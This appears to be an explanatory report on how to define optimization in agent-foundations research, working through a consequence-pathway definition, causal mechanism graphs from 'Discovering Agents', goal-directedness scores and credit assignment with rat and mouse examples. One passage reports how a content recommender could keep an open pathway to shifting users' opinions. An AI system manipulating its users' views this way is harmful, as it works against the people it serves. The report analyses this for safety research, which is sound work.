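# What counts as optimization: the requirement that an action's consequence be stored and used to choose the action more often

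## The question and the proposed definition

In ordinary speech, to optimize something is to make it as good as possible. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that tries to define terms such as "agent" and "goal" precisely, use the word more broadly. They say a physical system is optimizing when it pushes the world toward particular outcomes, even if nobody has specified those outcomes. A chess program is the standard example. Natural selection usually counts too, but a stone lying in a field usually doesn't. Researchers have no generally accepted rule for deciding the cases in between.

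A ball released on a hillside rolls to the bottom of the valley. A hungry rat in a cage bumps against a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and over the next hour the rat presses the lever more and more often. An observer could predict either result, but the explanations differ. At each point the ball follows the slope under it. Its earlier rolling determines which slope it meets next, but doesn't make it any readier to roll downhill. The rat becomes readier to press the lever because pressing brought food. If pressing had brought no food, the rat would presumably have kept bumping into the lever about as often as it did at first.

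Under one proposed definition of optimization, a system optimizes when there is a causal pathway from the fact "action X has consequence Y" to the system taking X more often than chance. This report calls that the consequence pathway.

### The four clauses

The sentence packs in four conditions:

1. X causes Y.
2. The system stores a trace of this.
3. The trace affects the system's later choices.
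4. The system then takes X more often than chance.

An action here is anything the system can do, or be, in more than one way. Pressing a lever is an action. So is having a white coat rather than a brown one, which matters if the definition is to cover evolution. A consequence is an effect of the action, not merely something that comes after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of tossing a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss has no effect on the next. Likewise, if a timer drops a pellet into the cage every minute, some pellets will land just after a press even though the press didn't cause them to drop.

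The second clause requires a store, meaning a physical state that carries a trace of the consequence until a later choice. In the rat, this is some change in the brain. The rat eats the pellet within seconds, so without a store the pellet could hardly affect a press ten minutes later. The third clause is needed because a store isn't enough. Suppose a camera above the cage films every press and every pellet. The film records that pressing brings food, probably better than the rat's brain does, but erasing it wouldn't change how the rat presses, because the rat doesn't use the film to choose.

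A stored trace can affect later choices by changing a system's policy, which is the rule, written down or built in, that fixes how often the system takes each action in each situation. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, treats a policy as a controller that one can evaluate by running it in an agent and seeing how the agent does. One method it describes starts from an initial policy, runs it many times and uses the results to improve it step by step. We could describe the rat's policy as a table of frequencies, showing, for example, in how many of every hundred ten-second spells the rat presses the lever when it is nearby and the light is on. The stored trace changes the numbers in the table. But a policy might instead stay fixed and take the trace as one of its inputs, like a standing instruction to repeat whatever worked a moment ago. The definition as it stands allows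 both, and some simple organisms, such as swimming bacteria, look more like the second.

The fourth clause needs a baseline rate to represent "chance", and it isn't obvious how to choose one. One could use the rate at which this rat pressed the lever before any food arrived, or the rate at which a second rat, in a cage with a dummy lever, presses it over the same hour. A rat that is getting hungrier, or getting used to the cage, may move around more and so hit the lever more often, whatever the lever does. Only the second baseline accounts for this. Treating all available actions as equally likely is simpler, but then the baseline depends on how finely one divides up the things a rat can do.

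Whichever baseline one picks, the increase can naturally be measured in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the rat does one of eight things in each ten-second spell, all equally often, and one of them is pressing. After an hour of pellets, it spends half of the spells pressing. The frequency of pressing has risen from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

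The best-known measure of optimization also uses bits, but to count something else. *Optimization*, the reference entry on LessWrong (the forum where much of this discussion takes place), defines optimization power as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of getting a result at least that good without optimization. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. The formula measures outcomes regardless of how they came about. If the valley floor takes up a thousandth of the landscape, a ball that comes to rest there scores about 10 bits relative to a ball placed at random, even though nothing is stored. So a high score alone can't show that there was a consequence pathway.

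The consequence pathway is a kind of feedback, since what the system does affects what it does next, but feedback is a much larger class. *PCT and Beyond* (2016), a paper that builds on perceptual control theory (a theory of behaviour as the control of what one perceives), describes negative feedback control as a search over possible actions for those whose perceived consequences best match an intention. Negative feedback shrinks the gap between the target and the reading, but one wrong sign in the controller can turn it into positive feedback, which widens the gap. The theory also has a slower process, reorganisation, which adjusts the controller's own settings, a job that engineers often do by hand. Reorganisation resembles the rat quite closely, since the current settings retain some information about how earlier ones worked out. It is much less clear that the fast loop, which reacts to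 the present error, stores anything about what its actions do.

### The mathematical sense of the word

Mathematics and computer science already have an exact concept of optimization, but it doesn't require learning from results. As Alex Flint (2020) explains in *The ground of optimization*, an optimization problem consists of an objective function to maximize or minimize and a feasible region to search. An optimization algorithm is a program that outputs a solution or a close approximation. For example, the function f(x) = (x − 3)² over the real numbers has its minimum at x = 3, which a program can find by setting the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero. The program never tries a wrong value, so it has no result to learn from.

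Other algorithms are much more like the rat. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) gives the example of simulated annealing, a search method that constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and then tries again. Each new candidate is a variation on one that the program has accepted, so a good score makes similar candidates more likely. Blind guess-and-check is a borderline case. The program draws candidates at random and keeps the best so far. The scores don't affect later draws, but they do determine the final output, so whether the program meets the definition depends on whether the "action" is the draw or the output. All of these programs are optimization algorithms in the mathematical sense, because that sense specifies only the task, whereas the proposed definition concerns the method.

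Another question is where the function comes from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, so he can treat it as a function and pick the inputs that bring the most reward. Emmy is acting in the real world. She has no such function, only an environment that contains her, and her choice is one of the facts about that environment. Since she ends up taking only one action, it isn't clear what it means for her to choose a better action than the rest.

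The consequence pathway avoids part of Emmy's problem. An observer inside the world can tell that the rat presses more often than it used to by counting presses, without a function that ranks every action the rat might have taken. However, the definition fits repeated actions best. If a decision comes up only once, "more often than chance" has to mean something like "with a higher probability than otherwise", which again raises the question of what else could have happened.

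### Why there is no agreed criterion

The practical motive for a criterion comes from AI. *Defining optimization*, a page by an agent-foundations group, attributes the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to strongly optimize their environment. A good definition would let researchers determine, at least in principle, whether a given system is doing this. The group also hopes for workable methods to estimate how strong the optimization is and what it is directed toward. For now, the group says, people mostly rely on recognizing optimization when they see it.

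Some of the trouble comes from defining optimization by results. Every system ends up in some state, and one can always claim that it was optimizing for that state. A bottle cap raises a similar worry. It confines water to a small region, much as an optimizer confines the world to a small set of outcomes, but hardly anyone wants to call it an optimizer. The consequence pathway handles this case fairly well. The fact that caps keep water in doesn't make this cap do anything more often, though it helps explain why people at the bottling plant keep putting caps on bottles. So there is a pathway, but it runs through the people.

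The ball is a harder case because writers disagree about whether it counts as an optimizer. The LessWrong entry counts it as less of an optimizer than the chess program Stockfish, because the best way to predict a ball is from the slope under it, while the best way to predict Stockfish is from the fact that it will win. This makes optimization a way for an observer to view a process. In a comment on Alex Altair's *introduction to optimization* (2023), the author treats optimization as a weaker notion than agency, one that includes balls rolling into basins, with agents as a special kind of optimizer. *Defining optimization* accepts the same result for attractors, sets of states toward which a system moves from many starting points. In the LessWrong thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* a reply calls the question open and suggests that a system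 is more optimizer-like the more reliably it reaches a target from any start and past any obstacle. Part of the field would therefore reject the contrast that motivates the consequence pathway, and an appeal to intuition about balls won't persuade them because they have already considered it and accepted the implication.

Another complaint is that most definitions require watching the system at work. The LessWrong post *optimizers to define or not to define* seeks a definition that could detect an optimizer before it acts. It proposes three conditions. Observation must increase the mutual information between the system and the part of the world it acts on (how much knowing one reveals about the other). The action must reduce the entropy of that part of the world, meaning the uncertainty about its state. The reduction must be greater when the system has observed more. A thermostat, which stores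 one bit recording whether the temperature is above a threshold, meets these conditions in an ordinary house. It fails on a ship in deep space, because a cabin that drifts between 20 and 22 degrees is less predictable than one that, without a thermostat, would stay at 2.725 kelvin. The post acknowledges that this looks inconsistent and that its definition still requires watching the system act.

This candidate and the consequence pathway both require the system to contain information, but about different things. The thermostat's one bit is about the state of the room, while the rat's trace is about what pressing does. The second and third clauses describe mechanism, so in principle one could check them by looking inside the system. Checking the fourth still requires either a count or enough understanding of the mechanism to predict the count.

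### One past event, or a general fact

The phrase "the fact that X has consequence Y" is ambiguous. It can refer to the record of one past event, such as a pellet following a lever press at 10:02, or to the general fact that pressing the lever leads to pellets.

Suppose a technician who has never touched the lever looks behind the cage, sees the wire that runs from it to the feeder, and presses the lever to get a pellet. There is no earlier press to record, so on the record reading her first press doesn't count as optimization. That seems strange, since she is the one participant who understands the apparatus. On the general-fact reading, her press does count. The wire makes the general fact true, and it affects what she does, because she sees it, forms a belief and acts on that belief. This is a reply to the possible objection that a general fact can't cause anything because it isn't an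 event.

Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, calls this second pattern consequentialist reasoning, in which an agent does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. Someone who wants a well-lit room can imagine a solar panel before one exists. *PCT and Beyond* says such an agent would need an internal estimate of how the world responds to actions, and equates searching over that estimate with planning.

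Psychologists divide behaviour in a similar way. *Instrumental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, distinguishes two kinds of action that happen in order to bring about an outcome, habitual and goal-directed. Roughly, in a habit, past rewards have strengthened the animal's tendency to press in a certain situation, and it need not think of food when it presses. In a goal-directed action, the animal presses because it expects food and wants some. The rat in the opening example could be doing either, so the example doesn't settle which reading the definition needs.

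The readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the lever isn't connected to the feeder, but the feeder happens to drop one pellet just after the rat's first press. The rat may well press more for a while. "This press was followed by a pellet" is true, the rat has stored it, and the trace affects what the rat does next. But there is no general fact that pressing produces pellets, and the definition's first clause also fails because the press didn't cause the pellet. Yet the trace in this rat could be identical to the trace in a rat whose lever works and who has pressed it once. The definition would then distinguish the two rats only by whether the lever is connected to the feeder.

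## The causal link: would the action change if its consequence changed?

One of the two rats has a working lever and the other got a single lucky pellet, and their brains may carry the same trace. An experimenter can still tell the cases apart by changing the lever. Suppose she rewires the first cage so that pellets arrive only while the rat leaves the lever alone. A rat that pressed because pressing brought food should now press less and less. The second cage has no connection to change, so the extra pressing there can't have come from one. (Psychologists also use a yoked control, a second animal that gets food whenever the first one earns some, whatever it does itself.)

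### Interventions and mechanism nodes

Researchers on causality call this kind of change an intervention. Their causal models list variables and give each one a rule for computing its value from its direct causes and random noise. In a drawing of the model, arrows run to each variable from its direct causes. An intervention replaces one of the rules. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a hard intervention as one that removes every arrow into a variable, cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, the experimenter might drop a pellet into the tray by hand at 10:02. A soft intervention puts in a different rule that can still depend on the old causes. She might, for example, set the feeder to respond to only four presses in ten.

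The consequence pathway is awkward to draw in such a model because it begins with the fact that pressing brings food. An ordinary causal graph represents that fact as an arrow, and arrows can start only from nodes, not from other arrows.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, get around this by adding a second node for every variable. They call the original variables object-level variables and the new ones mechanism variables. A mechanism variable determines how its object-level variable depends on its direct causes. For the pellet, the mechanism is the wiring between lever and feeder, and for the press it is the rat's policy. Rewiring the cage is then an ordinary intervention on the pellet's mechanism variable. If the rat's policy changes in response, we draw the consequence pathway as an arrow from the wiring to the policy.

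Arrows between mechanisms are unusual, because much work on causality assumes that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. For instance, air gets colder with altitude in much the same way in every country, however mountainous. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent's policy breaks this assumption. Roughly, they define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. This condition is close to the first and third clauses of the proposed definition combined, though it defines agents rather than optimizers, and some writers count balls as optimizers but not as agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses the same kind of graph, with the mechanisms in a separate model that may contain loops.

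### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the side it did not choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse chooses without knowing which side it is on. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a shorter account for general readers, the same group labels the three mechanisms "policy", "iciness" and "cheese distribution".

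A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time. It can do so by keeping its footing and finding the cheese on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or by slipping to the left and finding the cheese there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). A mouse that chooses to go left gets the cheese 30% of the time (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9).

If the slip probability rises to 0.75, the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, so the figures swap, and right succeeds 30% of the time and left 70%. A mouse whose policy depends on consequences will switch to left once it has had time to learn this, so the graph gets an arrow from iciness to policy. The mouse would also switch if the slip probability kept its original value but the cheese were on the right only one time in ten, so the graph gets a second arrow, from cheese distribution to policy.

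A mouse that always goes right, say because of a twist in its neck, does exactly what the first mouse does on the original ice and gets just as much cheese, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them there. On the worse ice it still goes right, and its success rate falls to 30%. Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. They use it against an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. That proposal depends only on what the system actually does, and the description of a single choice between two options can hardly be shortened.

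Let s be the slip probability and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. The chance of getting cheese is (1 − 2s)(2q − 1) higher when the mouse chooses right than when it chooses left. This difference is the contingency of cheese on going right. On the original ice it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and on the worse ice it is −0.4. A mouse that always picks the better side responds only to the sign of the contingency. If the slip probability rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the contingency falls from 0.4 to 0.16, but this mouse still goes right every time. An experimenter who sees no change therefore can't conclude that there is no pathway, since her intervention may have been too mild.

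At s = 0.5 the contingency is zero, which suggests using how often the mouse goes right when its choice makes no difference to the cheese as the baseline for the fourth clause. This seems sensible for a real animal, but it can fail for the idealized mouse because Kenton and colleagues assume that agents break ties in a fixed order. If "right" comes first in that order, the mouse goes right every time at both s = 0.25 and s = 0.5. It then doesn't go right more often than the baseline at s = 0.25, even though it would switch direction if the ice were worse. So a system can pass the intervention test and fail the frequency clause, at least with this baseline.

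### What the arrow leaves out

The mouse can switch only if it can find out about the ice. Kenton and colleagues imagine it going through the same small world repeatedly and adjusting its policy between rounds. An intervention on a mechanism changes every round, so the mouse can adapt, whereas an intervention on an object-level variable changes a single round after the learning has settled. If someone picks up the mouse once and puts it down on the left, for example, the round ends before the policy can adjust.

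An appendix to the paper derives a graph from repetition of this kind. A simple learning program picks one of several options, gets a reward and picks again. In a graph of two rounds, the rule that sets the rewards affects the first reward, which affects the policy in the second round. The derivation removes the first pick and the first reward, replacing the path through them with a single arrow. Merging the two rounds' copies of each mechanism then leaves an arrow from the reward rule to the policy.

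This simplification also removes the store. In the two-round drawing, something has to carry the first reward forward to the second pick, but the merged drawing has only an arrow. A mouse that learned about the ice by slipping would have the same arrow as a person who read a warning sign. The test therefore suits the general-fact reading of the definition, and the technician who looked at the wiring passes it without having pressed the lever. The test can't establish the second clause, because that requires finding out how the system adapts.

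An arrow can also be present when it doesn't explain the current behaviour, because it means only that some change in the mechanism would change the policy. The rat with the lucky pellet would learn from a working lever, so a graph of that rat and its cage has the arrow from wiring to policy, even though a coincidence caused its present burst of pressing. To find out whether the wiring explains a particular rise in pressing, one has to compare what this rat did with what it would have done in the same hour under different wiring, with the same lucky pellet.

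### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn the test into a procedure for finding agents. It starts from a list of variables, split into object-level variables and mechanisms but not labelled as choices or goals. First, the experimenter holds all the variables fixed except two, sets one of those two to different values, and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. If it changes under any setting of the rest, she draws an arrow from the variable she set to the other. She does this for every pair, in both directions.

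The next step is to find out which consequence the action is for. Choosing right has two consequences for the mouse, a new position and (usually) some cheese, and its policy responds to the mechanisms behind both. Suppose the experimenter now makes the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse stands, and gives the mouse time to learn this. Changes in the ice then stop affecting its choice, so its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model to cut, so the arrow from cheese distribution to policy stays. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it remains after the consequence's effects are cut. They add that the arrow must disappear when the experimenter cuts the choice off from its effects, since otherwise the policy is responding for some other reason.

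The labels follow from the terminal arrows. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility, something the agent values for its own sake, if its mechanism sends one out. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The consequence-pathway definition has no step for labeling variables this way. Both the position and the cheese would qualify as its consequence Y, so identifying what a system is optimizing *for* also requires something like terminal arrows.

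The pathway can consist of several arrows, and the paper shows why this matters with a system that recommends content. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to shift people's opinions. But if the developers built the user model from past clicks, the way people's opinions respond to recommendations affects the user model, which affects the policy. The pathway the proposal was meant to close is then still open. If the developers built the model in some other way, the pathway may be closed. The original diagram of the system looks the same in both cases.

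Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right labels under five assumptions. The first two are that agents choose the best available policy after every intervention and that they break ties in a fixed order. The other three are that the experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule, that only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows, and that each separate cluster of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent. The procedure can still find decisions under weaker conditions, roughly that the interventions change which policy is best and that the agent can respond, but it may then also label some non-decisions as decisions.

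The assumption that only decisions receive terminal arrows matters most for the definition of optimization. It excludes any process that adapts to its own consequences without being a decision. The proof therefore doesn't support the claim that everything that adapts this way is an agent, because it assumes this.

The paper acknowledges that the assumption about clusters fails in realistic cases. If a person and a robot share one utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent. If an agent can reach its goal only by influencing another agent's policy, the procedure fails to detect the first agent. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Without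 the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. In an online reply to a reader, Kenton expected that a coarser choice of variables would still reveal whether there was any agent, but had no results on this.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents* (2022), raises a more basic objection. It says the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In its example, a mouse observes which side the cheese is on and goes there. One can draw the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism that fixes how moving leads to cheese. The two drawings have essentially the same causal structure, but the 2022 procedure finds an agent only in the second.

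Critics had raised the same worry in the comments on the forum version of *Discovering Agents*, where one of the authors replied that repetition separates mechanisms from ordinary variables. The cheese's location on a given day is an ordinary variable, and the long-run odds of finding it on each side are the mechanism. This handles the example fairly well, but only for systems that meet the same situation many times. A commenter also pointed out that people can change a policy after a single event, which makes the distinction between one round and the long run less clear than it appears in the graphs.

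MacDermott and colleagues drop the split and measure goal-directedness on a scale. Their score is roughly how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural-log units, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

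This score can't distinguish the two mice on the ice, though it is more informative than a yes or no. Going right is the single best choice on the original ice, so the mouse with the twisted neck scores a full bit for pursuing cheese, the same as the mouse that would switch. The mouse with the twisted neck also scores a full bit on the worse ice, because perfectly avoiding a goal gets the same score as perfectly pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure may not carry over to new conditions, and they suggest that computing it under interventions might help, which would bring back part of the 2022 approach.

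The 2022 procedure would also take a lot of computation. Kenton roughly estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the procedure as written also goes through every setting of the remaining variables, and each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of settings. One of the paper's authors replied to such worries that the procedure's main value is conceptual, because being able to run the experiment in principle is enough to give the word "agent" a definite meaning.

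### Whose adaptation counts?

Even when the experiment is clear, people disagree about what has to adapt. For example, a thermostat turns on a heater when the room is cold. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room instead, the thermostat will still turn it on the next time the room gets cold, and will leave it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat can compensate for an open window, because that requires more heating under the same policy, but the altered heater requires a different policy.

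The thermostat therefore fails the intervention test. But its designers would presumably have wired it the other way round if they had known that the device would cool. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but a thermostat alone isn't. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy during training to get more reward. Developers usually freeze the policy after training, so it no longer adapts, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy.

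The thermostat's output changes whenever the temperature does, but this ordinary behaviour isn't adaptation. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a gardener, Mr Jones, who decides whether to water based on the forecast. His actions change with the weather under a fixed policy. The consequence pathway requires the policy itself to change when the consequences of watering change. Mr Jones meets this requirement if he would water less after replacing his lawn with a grass that needs less water.

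In the forum comments, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The author contrasted both with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or re-evolved, but described these thoughts as half-developed.

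Read literally, the proposed definition seems to count the thermostat as an optimizer. Engineers wired the thermostat as they did because heaters warm rooms, so the wiring is a physical state that carries a trace of that fact. Because of that trace, the thermostat turns the heater on in cold rooms more often than a randomly wired box would. This satisfies all four clauses of the definition. The thermostat fails only if we add that the pathway must still be open, so that changing the heater today would change the policy later.

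The generous reading is hard to limit, because it also covers doorstops and bottle caps. A doorstop is a wedge because wedges hold doors open, and its maker would have chosen another shape if they didn't. The maker seems to do all the optimizing, even if we count the doorstop and its maker as one optimizer. One forum commenter thought most readers would find such a combination strange, because they think of an agent as a physical system, and a thermostat plus its design history isn't one in any ordinary sense.

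The strict reading also has an odd result. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and then receives a drug that blocks new learning but leaves old habits intact. It keeps pressing because pressing brought food in the past, but it would keep pressing even if someone disconnected the lever. On the strict reading, the rat stopped optimizing when the drug took effect, although its behaviour did not change at that moment. One could accept this and say that the rat's pressing is now a product of earlier optimization.

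The drugged rat still differs from the thermostat in how it came to act as it does. Its own presses brought the food that shaped its policy, whereas engineers who already knew about heaters wired the thermostat. A frozen policy from reinforcement learning is more like the drugged rat, because during training the program took the actions whose results changed it. Kenton and colleagues don't need to separate the rat from the thermostat, since neither now adapts, but a definition that requires a stored consequence might have to.

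| System | Would its policy adapt now? | Did results of its own earlier actions shape its policy? | Did facts about consequences shape its policy by any route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat with a working lever | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technician who has seen the wiring | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rat after the drug | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen policy after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
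| Mouse with a twisted neck | No | No | No |

Requiring a history of the system's own actions would exclude the thermostat and still include the drugged rat, but it would also exclude the technician, as the record reading did.

In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest intervening at different timescales to measure how quickly and how well a system adapts. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. They also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of agents, which groups them by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others.

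On this approach, whether a thermostat optimizes depends on what the system includes and how long it has to respond. The box on the wall will never change its policy, but a company that designs and sells thermostats could change it in the next model. Both answers are useful, but for different predictions. Knowing how the thermostat came to be wired helps to predict what it will do in an ordinary house, because the designers had such houses in mind. Predicting what will happen after someone changes what the heater does requires knowing whether anything can still rewrite the policy.

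## How a stored consequence makes an action more frequent

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a pedal. A cat would claw and bite at the slats until it happened to trigger the release, and then it got out and ate. On later trials it got out sooner, and most of the useless clawing gradually disappeared. Thorndike's explanation, which became known as the law of effect, was that when satisfaction closely follows an act, the connection between the situation and the act grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat the act in that situation.

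Thorndike's law of effect describes most of the consequence pathway. Food is the consequence, the strengthened connection is the store, and the animal's later choices change because of it. But the law only requires satisfaction to *follow* the act, whereas the proposed definition requires the act to cause it. Under the law, a pellet that arrives by coincidence after a lever press strengthens pressing just as a pellet produced by the press does. Thorndike also held at first that discomfort weakens an act. The definition covers only actions that become more frequent, so to apply it to a rat that stops touching an electrified lever, we have to count leaving the lever alone as the action and avoiding a shock as its consequence.

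B. F. Skinner, who studied learning in rats and pigeons, argued in "Selection by Consequences" (1981) that the same kind of causation shapes species through natural selection, an individual's behaviour through reinforcement, and cultures through the survival of practices that help the group. He contrasted it with the pushes and pulls of mechanics and thought it occurred only in living things and the machines they make.

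### Proposal, promotion and action

Some work in agent foundations divides a decision into three steps. Proposal generates candidate actions, promotion favours some over others by some criterion, and action turns the result into behaviour. For a cat in Thorndike's box, clawing, biting and pulling the loop are all proposals. A stored trace of past feeding could affect any of the steps. The cat might turn to the loop sooner, be readier to pull it, or pull it more skilfully.

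The rat in the opening example went from pressing the lever in one spell out of eight to pressing it in one out of two, a rise of 2 bits. Suppose that at first it approached the lever in a quarter of the spells and pressed it in half of those (1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8). After an hour of pellets, it approaches in half of the spells and always presses. Approaching twice as often (proposal) adds one bit, and pressing twice as often after approaching (promotion) adds the other. Someone who only counts presses can't separate the two, and the definition doesn't require it. But promotion can't help an action that the system never proposes, so a cat that never touches the loop won't learn what the loop does.

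Promotion can pick one option or keep several. A chess player settles on one move and drops the rest, while natural selection keeps many variants and changes how common each one is, with gene frequencies as the store. A reaction, such as that of the mouse with the twisted neck, has only one proposal, so there is nothing to promote.

### Which action gets the credit?

If the feeder takes a minute to respond to a press, the rat may be grooming when the pellet drops. The law of effect then predicts more grooming, even though pressing caused the pellet. The rat stored a trace of the pellet but attached it to the wrong action, so pressing doesn't become more frequent.

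Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in a strategy that has several interacting parts. He gives the example of a critical action at time 12 that is rewarded only at time 32. A learner that can rerun the task many times can avoid the problem by trying complete strategies and comparing their total rewards, but an animal can't do this because it lives only once.

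One solution is to use a model of what affects what. A company whose profits fall can often tell whether sales dropped or production costs rose, so it has some idea which part of its strategy to change. Another solution is to credit every action that came before the reward and let the mistakes cancel out. This works on average, but it is slow. Suppose a rat presses two levers, A and B, at random 21 times, and a pellet drops at the end only if the first press was on A. Each pellet strengthens every press in the run. In the rewarded runs, the first press always adds one to A's count. The other twenty presses favour neither lever on average, but the difference between their A and B counts has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, which is more than four times the signal from the first press. It takes 80 rewarded runs to bring the noise in the average down to half the signal, provided the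 rat's habits stay the same in the meantime. Demski adds that this method seems to need the learner to return to the same situations over and over, which could take far too long in real life.

Credit can also pass backwards along a chain of actions. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on systems made of many small procedures that triggered one another. Under one early scheme, a procedure that produced a good output received credit and passed some of it back to whichever procedure had triggered it. This soon led to parasites, which collected credit by triggering useful procedures without contributing anything themselves. The credit made them run more and more often, even though the reward would have arrived without them. More recently, *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposed weighting past decisions by how likely they were to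 have led to the observed outcome.

Even a learner that matches every reward to the right action doesn't know what would have happened if it had acted differently. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that prediction is easier because someone who forecasts rain and sees sunshine knows which forecast would have been better. By contrast, someone who presses a lever and gets one pellet doesn't know whether the other lever would have given two. Demski speculates that learning to act therefore depends on first learning to predict how well things are going, except in evolution, where reproductive success supplies the feedback directly. However, simple rules that predict nothing can do quite well when the same choice keeps coming up.

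### A rule with two actions

Suppose a rat repeatedly chooses between levers A and B. Pressing A brings a pellet with probability 0.8, and pressing B with probability 0.2. Let p be the probability that the rat chooses A. Each pellet moves the probability of choosing the lever that produced it a fraction *a* of the way to 1. With *a* = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a pellet from A raises p to 0.55, and a pellet from B lowers it to 0.45. A press without a pellet leaves p unchanged.

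A pellet from A arrives with probability 0.8p and raises p by a(1 − p). A pellet from B arrives with probability 0.2(1 − p) and lowers p by ap. The expected change in p is therefore

0.8p × a(1 − p) − 0.2(1 − p) × ap = 0.6 × a × p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, the expected increase in p is 0.015 per choice. If p moved by exactly the expected amount each time, it would take about 37 choices to get from 0.5 to 0.9.

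The 0.6 is the contingency (0.8 − 0.2). It arises because each lever's pellets lower the probability of pressing the other, even though the rule never calculates it. The factor p(1 − p) slows learning when one lever already dominates, because the rat then hardly ever tries the other.

Only p is stored here. It doesn't record separate events, and many different histories lead to the same value. Later pellets count for a little more than earlier ones. Starting from 0.5, a pellet from A and then one from B leave p at 0.495, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.505.

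A larger *a* makes learning faster but less reliable. If *a* is 1, the first pellet permanently fixes which lever the rat presses, and in one run out of five that pellet comes from B. With *a* = 0.1, fewer than one run in a thousand ends up on B. But the smaller step doesn't prevent this mistake when both levers usually deliver a pellet. Suppose A delivers one with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. The contingency is 0.1, the same as if A delivered one with probability 0.1 and B never did. When B never delivers a pellet, p can only rise. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, most pellets would have arrived whichever lever the rat pressed, and roughly a quarter of runs end up on B. The rule can't discount those pellets because it has no information about what the other lever would have done.

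Learning can also prevent later learning. Suppose p has reached 0.999 when the experimenter swaps the two levers' pellet rates. The rat tries B about once in a thousand choices, and the occasional pellet from A makes B even rarer. The chance that the rat ever gets another pellet from B is about 4%. So this rat would usually fail the intervention test from the previous section, much like the rat that received the drug, even though its preference for A came only from the consequences of its choices.

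If each lever instead delivers a pellet with probability 0.5, the expected change in p is zero for every value of p. At p = 0.9, for instance, A delivers a pellet on 45% of all choices and each pellet raises p by 0.01, while B delivers a pellet on 5% of all choices and each pellet lowers p by 0.09. The expected increase and the expected decrease are both 0.0045 per choice.

But any particular run drifts. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the rat chooses evenly and 0 when it always chooses the same lever. Its average over many runs shrinks by a fraction a²/2 (here 0.5%) with each choice, so it halves about every 138 choices and is down to about 0.0017 after 1,000. By then, in at least nine runs out of ten, the rat chooses one lever more than 98% of the time. The favored lever is A in half of the runs and B in the other half.

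In one of these runs, the rat comes to press lever A far more often than it did at first. Pressing A produces pellets, and the rat has stored a trace of them. From this run alone, we might conclude that the rat had discovered a better lever. Whether the increase counts as optimization depends on what we compare A with. If doing nothing brings no food, the consequences of pressing A explain why the rat presses A rather than doing nothing, but not why it presses A rather than B.

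### Superstition and yoked controls

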